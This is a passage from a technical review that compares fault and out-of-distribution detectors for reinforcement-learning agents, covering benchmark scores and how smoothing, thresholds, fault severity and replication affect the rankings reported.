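| Window features | 0.913 | 0.698 | 0.962 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.879 | 0.898 |
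| Ensemble disagreement | 0.829 | 0.823 | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| Occupancy only | 0.683 | 0.871 | 0.877 | 0.927 | 0.936 | 0.878 | 0.862 |
| Autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.780 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.788 | 0.861 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.753 | 0.645 | 0.890 | 0.916 | 0.959 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| CUSUM | 0.637 | 0.597 | 0.860 | 0.884 | 0.877 | 0.585 | 0.740 |
| Kernel density | 0.816 | 0.696 | 0.769 | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.715 |
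| Lyapunov divergence | 0.656 | 0.594 | 0.755 | 0.680 | 0.657 | 0.439 | 0.630 |

ACTI leads PEDM by 0.041 on average, and about two fifths of that lead comes from Breakout. Without Breakout, the average lead falls to 0.028. On Humanoid, ACTI leads by only 0.007.

Nasvytis and colleagues reported that DEXTER beat the best existing OOD detectors. Here it trails PEDM on average, although it leads on LunarLander and Breakout. The plain window features beat DEXTER in every environment except Acrobot. This fits the DEEDEE result that most of DEXTER's hundreds of features add little.

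### A different winner in almost every environment

Among the eleven established detectors, window features lead on LunarLander and Breakout, DEXTER+C leads on HalfCheetah and Ant, and PEDM leads on Humanoid. On Acrobot, single-model prediction error and PEDM are within 0.001 of each other.

Among the stronger detectors, the window features vary most across environments. They score 0.964 on Ant but 0.698 on Acrobot, where even ensemble disagreement scores higher. Acrobot's two-link pendulum moves through a wide range of positions and speeds in normal operation, so few movements probably look unusual to a detector that compares them with all normal experience. Mahalanobis distance also scores poorly there. A dynamics model predicts each movement from the current state, so the range of movements it treats as normal is narrower.

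PEDM scores 0.981 on Humanoid but 0.805 on Breakout, where it ranks fifth among the established detectors. The detectors receive Breakout as 128 numbers, a fixed random projection of the last four frames, so PEDM's random samples are even less likely to include a close match than on the robots. This may explain why the single model, which draws no samples, does slightly better on Breakout.

The ranking by average score across the six environments can depend on a single environment. Without Acrobot, window features rise from fifth among the established detectors to first, with 0.938 against 0.920 for PEDM. Without Breakout, PEDM leads window features by 0.940 to 0.902. Retraining the policy affects scores much less than changing the environment. The interval for window features runs from 0.898 to 0.934 on LunarLander and from 0.694 to 0.702 on Acrobot, while their scores differ by up to 0.28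 between environments.

LunarLander is the only environment where the new ranking can be checked against the old one. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues found that PEDM beat window features, 0.874 to 0.839, but in the LunarLander column above, window features lead 0.913 to 0.885. The reversal comes mostly from the choice of faults. Eight of the nine faults passed the screening on LunarLander, and averaged over all eight, PEDM leads again, about 0.84 to 0.81. Its lead on the same eight faults in OOD-RL-Bench was about 0.02. Fault strengths differ between the two tests, so the match is only approximate, but PEDM kept its small lead on this wider mix with ten retrained landers.

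### The fifteen other pairings

The researchers left fifteen pairings of environment and fault out of the main ranking. These passed the screening, but their faults were not common to all six environments. They include most of the changes to the physics, and detectors generally score lower on them. The table shows scores for five of the established detectors, averaged over the five severities. In each row, one of these five has the highest score of all eleven detectors.

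| Environment and fault | PEDM | Single model | Window features | DEXTER | DEXTER+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, correlation break | 0.932 | 0.898 | 0.940 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| LunarLander, dynamics scaling | 0.790 | 0.686 | 0.723 | 0.737 | 0.711 |
| LunarLander, gradual drift | 0.729 | 0.633 | 0.657 | 0.679 | 0.657 |
| LunarLander, observation delay | 0.733 | 0.688 | 0.514 | 0.508 | 0.570 |
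| Acrobot, dynamics scaling | 0.948 | 0.868 | 0.621 | 0.766 | 0.709 |
| Acrobot, gradual drift | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.584 | 0.707 | 0.655 |
| Acrobot, action-conditioned dynamics | 0.622 | 0.565 | 0.490 | 0.545 | 0.541 |
| HalfCheetah, correlation break | 0.943 | 0.909 | 0.794 | 0.785 | 0.914 |
| Ant, correlation break | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.819 | 0.755 | 0.862 |
| Humanoid, correlation break | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.836 | 0.757 | 0.832 |
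| Breakout, correlation break | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.657 |
| Breakout, dynamics scaling | 0.727 | 0.833 | 0.917 | 0.874 | 0.804 |
| Breakout, gradual drift | 0.667 | 0.759 | 0.847 | 0.801 | 0.744 |
| Breakout, observation delay | 0.540 | 0.493 | 0.515 | 0.639 | 0.720 |
| Breakout, action-conditioned dynamics | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.586 | 0.566 | 0.480 |

No single ranking holds across all fifteen rows. PEDM leads the established detectors in nine of the ten rows outside Breakout but in none of the five Breakout rows, where three other detectors share the lead.

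Mittag and colleagues instead count first places, and find that ACTI, its state-only version or its hybrid comes first in ten of the fifteen pairings and PEDM in only two. That count compares PEDM with three versions of one method, which can keep it out of first place. Still, ACTI does better than PEDM on many of these faults. The largest gap is on Breakout's action-conditioned dynamics, where ACTI scores 0.894. Averaging over 20 steps may help there, because it spreads the signal from the steps where the fault acts to the steps in between.

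On some pairings nothing works well. No detector exceeds 0.645 on Acrobot's action-conditioned dynamics or 0.733 on delayed observations.

CUSUM scores between 0.37 and 0.48 on the correlation break in all five environments that include it. Shuffling a reading over time breaks up the long stretches it normally spends above or below its mean, so the running sum grows less during the fault than on the clean twin.

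### One model, five models and their disagreement

The ensemble adds little on the four shared faults. PEDM averages 0.917 and the single model 0.911, with overlapping intervals. The single model is slightly better on LunarLander, Acrobot and Breakout, and PEDM leads by 0.014 to 0.023 on the three robots. Most of the shared faults corrupt the readings, which one competent model can detect.

PEDM beats the single model in all ten rows outside Breakout, averaging 0.84 against 0.78. The gap is widest where the physics changes, at about 0.10 on LunarLander's dynamics scaling. The test doesn't show whether the number of networks causes the gap, because PEDM also predicts a variance and keeps the smallest error among many samples, and the single model does neither.

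The evidence against ensemble disagreement is clearer. This method uses several networks but not the outcome, while the single model does use the outcome. Ensemble disagreement scores lower than the single model in all six environments on the shared faults and in thirteen of the fifteen other pairings. On Acrobot's dynamics scaling, it scores 0.587 and the single model scores 0.868.

Two studies of world models differ on how well disagreement predicts a model's own errors, and neither tests an injected fault. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured the rank correlation between disagreement and the actual error of predicted features. It was 0.678 on data resembling the task policy's behaviour and 0.027 on data from random behaviour, a result the paper treats as inconclusive. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a reproduction study of a robot world model, disagreement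 tracked error even within a single rollout, and the correlation stayed at 0.995 after the study controlled for the robot's commanded speed and the difficulty of each episode.

### Why ACTI won

Mittag and colleagues fixed three comparisons before seeing any detector's results: ACTI against its state-only version, the forward-only control and PEDM. They tested the differences between paired policies and corrected for multiple tests. The table gives ACTI's score minus the other detector's, with 95% intervals. Positive differences favour ACTI in the first two rows, and negative differences favour it in the last two.

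| Measure | Minus state-only | Minus forward-only | Minus PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.010 (0.008 to 0.011) | −0.002 (−0.004 to 0.001) | 0.041 (0.037 to 0.044) |
| AUPRC | 0.010 (0.008 to 0.011) | −0.004 (−0.005 to −0.002) | 0.040 (0.036 to 0.043) |
| False-positive rate at 95% recall | −0.022 (−0.027 to −0.017) | 0.006 (0.000 to 0.011) | −0.092 (−0.100 to −0.082) |
| Steps to alarm | −6.4 (−10.6 to −3.2) | 2.2 (1.4 to 3.2) | −1.4 (−3.5 to 0.7) |

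ACTI is significantly better than PEDM on every metric except alarm speed. The forward-only control does not differ significantly from ACTI on AUROC or false-positive rate, and is significantly better than ACTI on AUPRC and alarm speed. Mittag and colleagues note that a non-significant difference does not prove the two equivalent, but the AUROC interval limits any gain from the backward model to about 0.001. They recommend the forward-only version and acknowledge that without this control they would have credited the wrong mechanism.

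They offer two explanations. Calibrating each time step may already remove the prediction difficulty that the backward model was meant to cancel. The two networks also learn from the same transitions, so their errors may be correlated.

There is also a more basic reason to doubt the contrast. If both models were exact, Bayes' rule would give

$$\log p(s'\mid s,a)-\log p(s\mid s',a)=\log p(s'\mid a)-\log p(s\mid a).$$

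The right-hand side depends only on how common the two states are for that action in normal runs, not on whether the step between them makes sense. If the agent that always pushes clockwise on a ring of four positions slips backwards once in a thousand steps, the probability of moving from 0 to 3 is 0.001. Since the agent visits every position equally often, the probability that it came from 0, given that it is now at 3, is also 0.001. The contrast is zero, as on a normal step, so it would not detect a reversed motor. The forward score $-\log q_f$ would jump from about 0.001 on a normal step to 6.9 on a backward one.

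ACTI works anyway because learned models are not exact. In the first toy problem, suppose that noise on ordinary steps has a standard deviation of 0.1, which the forward model estimates correctly and the reverse model overestimates as 0.12. When the gain doubles, both models are wrong by 1. The forward log-likelihood falls by 50 and the reverse one by about 35, so the contrast moves by 15. The contrast's normal spread is smaller in the same proportion, so when calibration divides each score by its normal spread, the forward log-likelihood and the contrast both score about 70.

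The direction of the move depends on which model is further off, which would explain why ACTI needs the absolute value. In a separate test on Breakout, the signed contrast had an AUROC of 0.491, the contrast with its sign reversed had 0.548, and the absolute deviation from normal had 0.922.

Including actions raised AUROC by only 0.010 over the state-only version. Mittag and colleagues attribute this to nearly deterministic policies, where the state already predicts the action. Actions help more when readings are delayed, because only the actions reveal the lag. On LunarLander with delayed readings, the state-only version scored 0.517 and ACTI about 0.68.

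The preprint doesn't report the forward-only control's AUROC, but subtracting the paired difference gives about 0.960. The ordinary single-model detector, also one forward network of modest size, scores 0.911. Most of that gap must come from how the two detectors convert errors into a score, since the control adds a likelihood with an estimated covariance, calibration for each time step and averaging over 20 steps.

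### Speed and cost

Every threshold flags about 5% of clean steps except DEXTER+C's, which flags 4.2%, so the alarm delays are easier to compare than those in OOD-RL-Bench. The accuracy and delay figures are averages over the shared faults, and the costs are medians over the six environments.

| Detector | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Steps to alarm | Fitting time (s) | Scoring time per step (µs) |
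|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.128 | 11.1 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| Single-model prediction error | 0.240 | 11.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| PEDM | 0.220 | 12.5 | 44 | 222 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.345 | 27.1 | 17 | 2.9 |
| Autoencoder | 0.329 | 30.7 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| Window features | 0.221 | 38.9 | 0.7 | 14 |
| DEXTER | 0.206 | 46.4 | 980 | 18,439 |
| Kernel density | 0.608 | 47.2 | 0.8 | 38 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.385 | 53.1 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
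| DEXTER+C | 0.285 | 131.8 | 980 | 18,439 |
| CUSUM | 0.505 | 182.5 | 0.05 | 2.6 |

A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would take about 19 steps on average to detect a fault. Averaged over weak and strong faults, the three quickest detectors are only seven or eight steps faster. Most of the others are slower than random alarms, probably because their false alarms come in bursts with long gaps between them.

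ACTI scores a transition about 127 times faster than PEDM and has about a ninth as many parameters (15,020 against 130,360). Whether this matters depends on the system. A controller that acts 50 times a second has 20,000 µs per step. PEDM would take about 1% of that at the median and 6% in its slowest environment. DEXTER would take nearly the whole step at the median and 117,000 µs in its slowest environment, almost six times the time available. These times come from scoring complete recorded runs and dividing by the number of steps, so scoring one step at a time on a live system could take longer.

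## How much of a reported lead comes from scoring and tuning?

ACTI leads PEDM by 0.041 AUROC in the later preprint, and PEDM leads the window features by 0.035 in OOD-RL-Bench. Both gaps are small compared with the effect of choices that have little to do with how well a detector models normal behaviour, such as which normal steps are used for comparison, whether the score is averaged over time, where the alarm threshold is set and how strong the faults are.

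### Scores that rise without a fault

The null baseline of OOD-RL-Bench puts fault labels on clean flights, so a detector that reacts only to faults should score 0.5. Mittag and colleagues found these values on LunarLander:

| Detector | AUROC with no fault |
|---|---|
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.81 |
| PEDM, ensemble disagreement, Mahalanobis distance | 0.66 to 0.68 |
| Window features | 0.64 |
| CUSUM | 0.64 |
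| Autoencoder | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.38 |

Only the autoencoder's 95% interval includes 0.5. Kernel density's score falls during a normal flight, so within-run labels make it look worse than it is. The Mahalanobis score rises on the same flights. One likely reason is that many flights end on or near the landing pad, in states that are far from the average of the whole flight but form a dense cluster.

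With within-run labels, the Lyapunov detector averaged 0.901 over the nine faults and PEDM averaged 0.935, a gap of only 0.034. When matched by time, they scored 0.539 and 0.874, a gap of 0.335. PEDM's drop of 0.061 is larger than its lead over the window features.

Subtracting the amount by which a detector's no-fault AUROC exceeds 0.5 from its within-run average gives about 0.59 for the Lyapunov detector and about 0.76 for PEDM. This lowers PEDM's score much more than time matching does, because AUROC can't exceed 1. For example, a detector with a no-fault AUROC of 0.67 that ranked every faulty step above every normal one would have a within-run score of 1.0 but an adjusted score of 0.83. Mittag and colleagues therefore rank detectors by the matched-time scores and use the adjustment to diagnose drift.

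In the later preprint, Mittag and colleagues repeated the no-fault check on six environments. Eight of the fifteen detectors separated the falsely labelled steps from the rest: ACTI, PEDM, CUSUM, the window features, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density, the autoencoder and Lyapunov divergence. Ensemble disagreement had drifted on the first LunarLander policy but passed this time, while the autoencoder had passed on that policy but drifted this time. Drift therefore depends on the environment and the policy as well as on the detector.

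ACTI's presence on the list is surprising, because its calibration subtracts the normal value at each time step and divides by the normal spread. The calibrated score can still drift if normal errors change shape during an episode, because the average size of a deviation depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its spread. For example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 has an average absolute deviation of 0.80. A score that is off by 10 in either direction on 1% of steps, and exactly at its normal value otherwise, also has a standard deviation of 1, but its average absolute deviation is 0.1.

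The drift in ACTI may also explain why a pilot overstated the benefit of giving ACTI's networks the agent's actions. In the pilot, which used within-run labels, the actions seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09. In the main test, which used matched times and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010. ACTI failed the no-fault check and the state-only version passed it, so within-run labels probably favoured ACTI. The pilot also used only one policy, so some of the difference may be chance.

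Mittag and colleagues also tested whether matching by time hides real detections. They took each faulty run and its clean twin, divided the steps after onset into blocks of 25, and randomly swapped the "clean" and "anomalous" labels of blocks. Swapping blocks instead of single steps accounts for the similarity of neighbouring scores. All fifteen detectors did significantly better with the true labels than with 1,000 shuffles. The Lyapunov detector passed with an average AUROC of 0.630, so passing shows only that a detector's scores carry some signal.

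### What averaging over twenty steps adds

ACTI averages its calibrated score over the last 20 steps. At the middle of the five severities, this raised its AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and its detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The table compares the effect of this averaging with the effects of the method's other parts. The first two rows are for the middle severity, and the others are averages over all five.

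| Change | Change in AUROC | Change in steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 20 steps instead of 1 | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Calibrate each time step instead of the whole run at once | +0.009 | −16.4 |
| Give the networks the action | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Add the backward model to the forward one | −0.002 | +2.2 |
| Add the forward model to the backward one | −0.001 | +0.5 |

Predicting only backwards in time works as well as the other two versions. With the same calibration and averaging, all three score within 0.002 of each other.

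Averaging scores over several steps helps partly because it reduces noise. Suppose a fault raises a score by half its normal standard deviation, and scores at different steps are independent. Single steps then give an AUROC of 0.64, and averages over 20 steps give 0.94. Real scores at neighbouring steps are correlated, so the actual gain is smaller.

The second reason is that many faults don't act on every step. On LunarLander, feature dropout with a setting of 0.1 zeroes each of the eight readings with probability 0.08. About half of the states after onset contain no altered reading, but the test labels those anomalous too. A detector that scores single states could catch every altered state and still have an AUROC of only 0.74. Nearly every window of 20 steps contains several altered readings, so an averaged score can rise throughout the fault.

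Calibration has little effect on AUROC but shortens the delay by 16 steps. A plausible reason is that errors are normally large in some phases of an episode, such as landing. With one calibration for the whole run, those phases raise the threshold, so the detector misses moderate errors in phases where errors are normally small.

### Did the rivals get the same treatment?

Mittag and colleagues describe calibration for each time step and averaging for ACTI, its variants and its controls, but not for the eleven established detectors. The window features, DEXTER and CUSUM do use some information from earlier time steps, but PEDM and the single-model prediction error, as described, score one transition at a time.

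The published scores also suggest that these two rivals were not smoothed. The forward-only control and the single-model detector each use one forward network, and the 0.049 gap between them equals the sum of the gains from averaging (0.040) and calibration (0.009). The match is only suggestive, because Mittag and colleagues measured those gains on ACTI at one severity, and the gain from using both may not equal their sum.

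If PEDM's score was not smoothed, averaging ACTI's score over 20 steps could account for ACTI's lead. That lead is 0.096 at the weakest severity and averages 0.027 over the other four, so it is probably about 0.03 at the middle severity. Averaging adds 0.040 to ACTI's score there, so without it ACTI would probably score about the same as PEDM or slightly lower. A fair test would average PEDM's score over 20 steps as well. PEDM might gain less than ACTI did, since taking the minimum over many samples already removes some of the noise, or it might catch up with ACTI.

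If the benchmark's code did smooth PEDM, the lead would have to come from the likelihood and the calibration, and the gap between the two single-network detectors would need another explanation. The main candidate would be the likelihood's covariance, which gives small errors more weight on readings that are normally easy to predict. ACTI would keep its speed advantage either way, because a running average takes almost no time to compute.

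This kind of control can matter a lot in research outside reinforcement learning. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (2026) compares two ways of scoring video segments with a model that answers questions about images. One uses the model's answer, which gives about seven distinct scores on average, and the other uses the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. On UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos, the probabilities led by 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. Applying the same smoothing to both methods cut the lead to 2.3 points at the widest setting, but the probabilities stayed ahead on average at every width.

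*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found that, on four datasets, the method of turning a model's errors into an anomaly score generally mattered more than the choice of model. On SWaT, a dataset from a water-treatment testbed, one autoencoder's F1-type score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6 depending on this method. When the models all used the same method, one that also smooths over time, all but one had F1-type scores between about 0.4 and 0.6.

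Smoothing is common in this field. *Low-count Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) recommends a moving average that gives recent scores more weight because it improved AUPRC in most settings and never lowered it. The paper also warns that smoothing may delay detection.

A reported lead can also depend on how a method assigns a window's score to individual steps. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* notes that a detector can place the score at the beginning, middle or end of the window, and a strict definition of a correct answer can penalise it for this choice alone. The benchmark entry in *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives each time step the average score of all the windows that cover it. Some of those windows end after the step, so a live alarm would have to wait for them. ACTI's average uses only the current and earlier steps, so its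 reported delays don't depend on future data.

Accumulating evidence over time does not help every detector. DEXTER+C, which uses a running sum, scores 0.033 higher than DEXTER on HalfCheetah but 0.047 lower on Breakout, and takes nearly three times as long to raise an alarm. PEDM's gain from smoothing therefore has to be measured, not inferred from ACTI's.

### Where the alarm threshold sits

Detection delay, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. PEDM's average delay was 271.9 steps in OOD-RL-Bench, with its maximum-score threshold, and 12.5 steps in the later preprint, with the 95th-percentile threshold also used for nearly all the other detectors.

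These two rules produce very different numbers of false alarms. If the held-out data contain 2,500 steps, a new normal step has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of exceeding their maximum, which gives about one false alarm in every five runs of 500 steps. The 95th percentile gives about 25 per run. PEDM's long delay in the first test is therefore partly due to its stricter threshold, and comparing it with the delays of detectors that had looser thresholds is unfair to PEDM.

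The threshold isn't the only difference between the two figures:

| | OOD-RL-Bench | Later preprint |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM's mean delay | 271.9 steps | 12.5 steps |
| Threshold | maximum held-out score | 95th percentile of clean scores |
| Environments | LunarLander | six |
| Policies | one | ten per environment |
| Faults in the average | nine | four |
| Severity | one setting per fault | five tiers |
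| Longest possible delay | 334 steps | about 333 or 667, depending on the environment |

The choice of faults can't explain the difference by itself. Even the fault that PEDM detected fastest in OOD-RL-Bench took it 115 steps on average, and the later average covers four of the same nine faults. Longer episodes would tend to increase the later figure. The change of environments may account for part of the drop, since a rare large error at touchdown raises a maximum much more than a percentile. Mittag and colleagues attribute the long delay to the threshold, which is the most likely main cause. A direct test would apply both threshold rules to the same recorded scores.

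The 12.5-step delay counts only the first alarm after the fault begins and ignores earlier false alarms. With a threshold that flags 5% of normal steps, a LunarLander run has about eight false alarms on average before the fault begins a third of the way through the episode, and a 1,000-step run has about 17. An operator who stopped the agent at the first alarm would usually have done so before the fault began. Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate per run, instead of per step, would give delays closer to what an operator would experience.

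### How strong the faults are

The severity of a fault can change a detector's score far more than the choice between the leading detectors. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues ran PEDM on dynamics scaling at five settings:

| Severity | Enlargement of each movement | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 times | 0.608 | 0.695 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 times | 0.714 | 0.564 |
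| 0.4 | 1.6 times | 0.826 | 0.397 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 times | 0.882 | 0.287 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 times | 0.927 | 0.170 |

PEDM would look close to useless on this fault in a benchmark that used only the first setting, and strong in one that used only the last. The sweep covers one detector, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of detectors changes with severity.

The later preprint gives some evidence that it does. The first two columns show the AUROC on the four shared faults, first at the weakest severity and then averaged over all five severities. The last column is the average over the four stronger severities, calculated from the other two columns.

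| Detector | Weakest | All five | Four stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.923 | 0.958 | 0.97 |
| PEDM | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.94 |
| Single-model prediction error | 0.809 | 0.911 | 0.94 |
| DEXTER | 0.780 | 0.905 | 0.94 |

PEDM, the single model and DEXTER score nearly the same once the weakest faults are left out, so their order in the overall ranking comes mostly from that severity. ACTI's lead over PEDM shrinks from 0.096 at the weakest severity to about 0.01 to 0.02 at the strongest, so the overall lead of 0.041 depends on giving each severity equal weight. This also fits the smoothing explanation, because strong faults are easy to detect from a single step and averaging adds little.

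Emphasising weak faults can be reasonable, because an operator gains most from a warning that comes before a fault becomes obvious. But a researcher who chose the severities after seeing the scores could report the same detector's lead as either 0.10 or 0.01.

### Choosing severity without seeing the scores

To rule this out, Mittag and colleagues set the severities in the later preprint before running any detector. They flew a pilot policy from 20 starting points at a range of settings for each fault and measured how much the fault changed the recorded run. For some faults they measured the average distance between the faulty and clean states, and for others the mismatch between the commanded and executed actions.

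They then used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can only rise or stay level. If four increasing settings have measured effects of 1, 3, 2 and 4, the fit replaces the 3 and 2, which are out of order, with their average, giving 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. The four settings provide only three distinct levels of effect. A fault needed at least five to qualify, one for each severity tier.

The procedure removed 15 of the 54 pairings of fault and environment:

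| Fault | Environments removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics scaling | HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid | strong settings made the results numerically unstable |
| Gradual drift | HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid | the same |
| Observation delay | Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid | the effect fell as the setting rose |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | HalfCheetah, Humanoid | too few levels of effect |
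| Action-conditioned dynamics | LunarLander, Ant | the triggering action was too rare or too common |
| Correlation break | Acrobot | too few levels of effect |

Repetitive motion may explain the problem with observation delay, because a longer delay can change the recording less than a shorter one. If a running robot repeats the same stride every ten steps, a reading that arrives five steps late is badly wrong, but one that arrives ten steps late is almost right.

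The exclusions affect some detectors more than others. Fourteen of the fifteen excluded pairings involve the four faults on which PEDM had led in OOD-RL-Bench, and the main ranking includes none of those faults. The remaining tests on the three simulated robots use corrupted recordings or the stuck actuator, and none alters the physics.

On LunarLander, the size of the new detector's lead depends heavily on the mix of faults. ACTI beats PEDM by 0.049 on the four shared faults. On the other four faults that qualified, it leads by 0.024 on the correlation break and 0.015 on dynamics scaling, but trails by 0.005 on gradual drift and about 0.05 on observation delay. Its average lead over all eight faults is about 0.02, less than half the figure in the main ranking.

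The tiers also come from a single pilot policy, so a fault at the 20% tier may have a larger or smaller effect on the ten policies in the test.

Blind selection prevents researchers from adjusting the faults to favor a detector, but they can still tune a detector to the faults. ACTI's 20-step window was fixed in advance, but later researchers can adjust their detectors to the published faults and severities. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend testing new detectors on fault families that the detectors' developers have not used.

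## Have the published results been reproduced?

A group that designs both a detector and its test can unintentionally fit one to the other, so a result is more convincing when another group obtains it. That group can rerun the published code, rebuild the detector from its description, or try it on new agents and faults. Most checks on these detectors come from groups that run an older detector as a baseline for their own new one, and their results can be compared with those in the older detector's paper.

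### Who proposed the winner?

The table lists the main head-to-head studies. A dash marks an unknown.

| Study | Environments | Detectors compared | Policies per environment | Detector seeds | Code | Leading detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and colleagues (2020) | grid task, LunarLander | bootstrap heads, dropout | — | — | — | own (bootstrap heads) |
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) | CartPole, Pendulum, Pong | ensemble, dropout, DropConnect | — | — | not public in 2023 | ensemble, not their own |
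| Danesh and Fern (2021) | seven control and robot tasks | RIQN and three others | 1 | — | — | own (RIQN) |
| Haider and colleagues (2023) | CartPole, HalfCheetah, Pusher, Reacher | PEDM and eight others | 1 | not stated | public | own (PEDM) |
| Zollicoffer and colleagues (2023) | MiniGrid, Atari, control tasks | surprise, pixel difference, RIQN | — | — | — | own (surprise) |
| Nasvytis and colleagues (2024) | CartPole, Acrobot, Reacher, pure noise | DEXTER, PEDM, two changepoint detectors | 1 per noise level | not stated | public | own (DEXTER) |
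| Prashant and colleagues (2025) | LunarLander, Ant, Pendulum, CartPole | autoencoder ensemble and four others | — | — | — | own (autoencoder ensemble) |
| Aljaafari and colleagues (2025) | CartPole, Reacher, Pusher | DEEDEE, DEXTER, PEDM, two changepoint detectors | — | — | — | own (DEEDEE) |
| Mittag and colleagues (2026), OOD-RL-Bench | LunarLander | eight | 1 | 1 | public | PEDM, not their own |
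| Mittag and colleagues (2026), later preprint | six | fifteen | 10 | 3 for learned detectors | announced, no address given | own (ACTI) |

Eight of the ten studies introduced a detector, and in all eight the new detector came first or matched the best on the main test. It often lost that position on a second test in the same paper. PEDM scored below RIQN's published results in four of seven environments with sensor faults, DEXTER scored below PEDM on severe faults, and DEEDEE scored below DEXTER on the older faults.

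This pattern can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. Researchers rarely publish a detector that loses in their own tests. They also tend to build a test around the weakness their detector is meant to fix, as Nasvytis and colleagues did with correlated noise, and they usually know how to tune their own method better than a rival's. Luck can add to the effect. If a group tries five equally good versions of a detector, and each measured AUROC has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the five will on average look about 0.023 better than it is.

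PEDM still came first in OOD-RL-Bench, whose developers had no detector of their own in the test and so lacked one of these incentives. That result supports PEDM more than its first place in its own paper does. But the benchmark tested only one lander and left out DEXTER, whose paper had already reported beating PEDM.

### PEDM in other hands

PEDM has the longest record of tests by other groups:

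| Test | Run by | PEDM's AUROC | PEDM's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe faults, four robot tasks | Haider and colleagues, its designers | 0.91 | first of nine |
| The same faults, CartPole and Reacher | Nasvytis and colleagues | 0.96 and 0.89 | first of two |
| Correlated noise, 32 settings | Nasvytis and colleagues | 0.50 to 0.87 | behind DEXTER in 30 |
| Changed physics, four environments | Prashant and colleagues | 0.71 | second of three |
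| Nine faults, LunarLander | Mittag and colleagues | 0.874 | first of eight |
| Four faults, six environments | Mittag and colleagues | 0.917 | fourth of fifteen, behind three versions of ACTI |

The second row shows the closest thing to a successful replication. Nasvytis and colleagues ran PEDM on the faults that PEDM's designers had built, and their averages on severe faults are within 0.01 of the originals, which were 0.96 on CartPole and 0.90 on Reacher. Although they were proposing a competing detector, they reported that PEDM did better on these faults.

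PEDM's results on minor faults did not replicate. PEDM's designers measured AUROCs of 0.55 on CartPole and 0.47 on Reacher, while Nasvytis and colleagues measured 0.65 and 0.64. When the fault scales CartPole's actions, PEDM scores 0.94 on the severe version and 0.59 on the minor one in Nasvytis and colleagues' tests. They use a two-sided AUROC, which can't fall below 0.5. This may explain the gap, because their 0.59 could correspond to a one-sided AUROC of 0.41.

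The published figures allow a check of this explanation. On CartPole, the five minor faults scored 0.59, 0.66, 0.82, 0.60 and 0.59. If the first two were really 0.41 and 0.34 (flipped, meaning subtracted from 1), the average would be 0.55, as in the original paper. On Reacher, the scores were 0.62, 0.59, 0.61, 0.64 and 0.74. If the second, third and fifth were really 0.41, 0.39 and 0.26, the average would be 0.46, against 0.47 in the original. The scoring rule could therefore account for the whole difference, but these matches don't establish that it does, because five scores can be flipped in 32 ways and a close match isn't surprising.

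Aljaafari and colleagues report PEDM scores on Reacher that are identical to those of Nasvytis and colleagues, so these scores probably don't come from a second run. Their Pusher scores are new, and average 0.75 on severe faults, compared with 0.85 in PEDM's own paper.

### DEXTER against its reimplementation

Mittag and colleagues implemented DEXTER and DEXTER+C for their later preprint. DEXTER averaged 0.905 (95% interval 0.900 to 0.910), and PEDM averaged 0.917 (0.914 to 0.921). DEXTER's designers had reported that it outperformed the best existing detectors, so this looks like a failed replication.

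The 2026 test is better described as testing something other than the claim made for DEXTER, which was mainly about noise that becomes correlated over time. None of the four shared faults in the test is of that kind. On Acrobot, DEXTER scored higher than PEDM when the observation noise was correlated (0.88 to 0.53), but PEDM scored higher on the 2026 faults (0.904 to 0.832).

Acrobot also accounts for DEXTER's entire deficit in the 2026 average, since both detectors average 0.920 over the other five environments. DEXTER does slightly better on false-positive rate at 95% recall, 0.206 against 0.220, and the intervals don't overlap. The two detectors therefore seem close on these faults. The claim about correlated noise still depends on the original experiments.

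DEXTER was slow to fit in both tests, taking 20 minutes in Aljaafari and colleagues' test and a median of about 16 minutes in the 2026 test, though the data differed.

### The recurrent quantile network, 2021 and 2023

The clearest failure to reproduce a result involves RIQN, Danesh and Fern's ensemble of recurrent quantile networks. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce its sensor-fault scores, so they copied the published ones. They don't report the scores they obtained or what went wrong, so the cause could be the code, the data, the training or the original figures.

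The two groups' agents performed similarly without faults, but their sensor faults differed in strength. The average fault-free reward on LunarLander was 214 in Danesh and Fern's runs and 222 in those of Haider and colleagues, and the groups' rewards in the other six environments were within 3% of each other. Averaged over the sensor faults, the LunarLander agent lost 35% of its reward in Danesh and Fern's runs and 74% in those of Haider and colleagues. The faults used by Haider and colleagues lowered the reward more in every environment except Ant.

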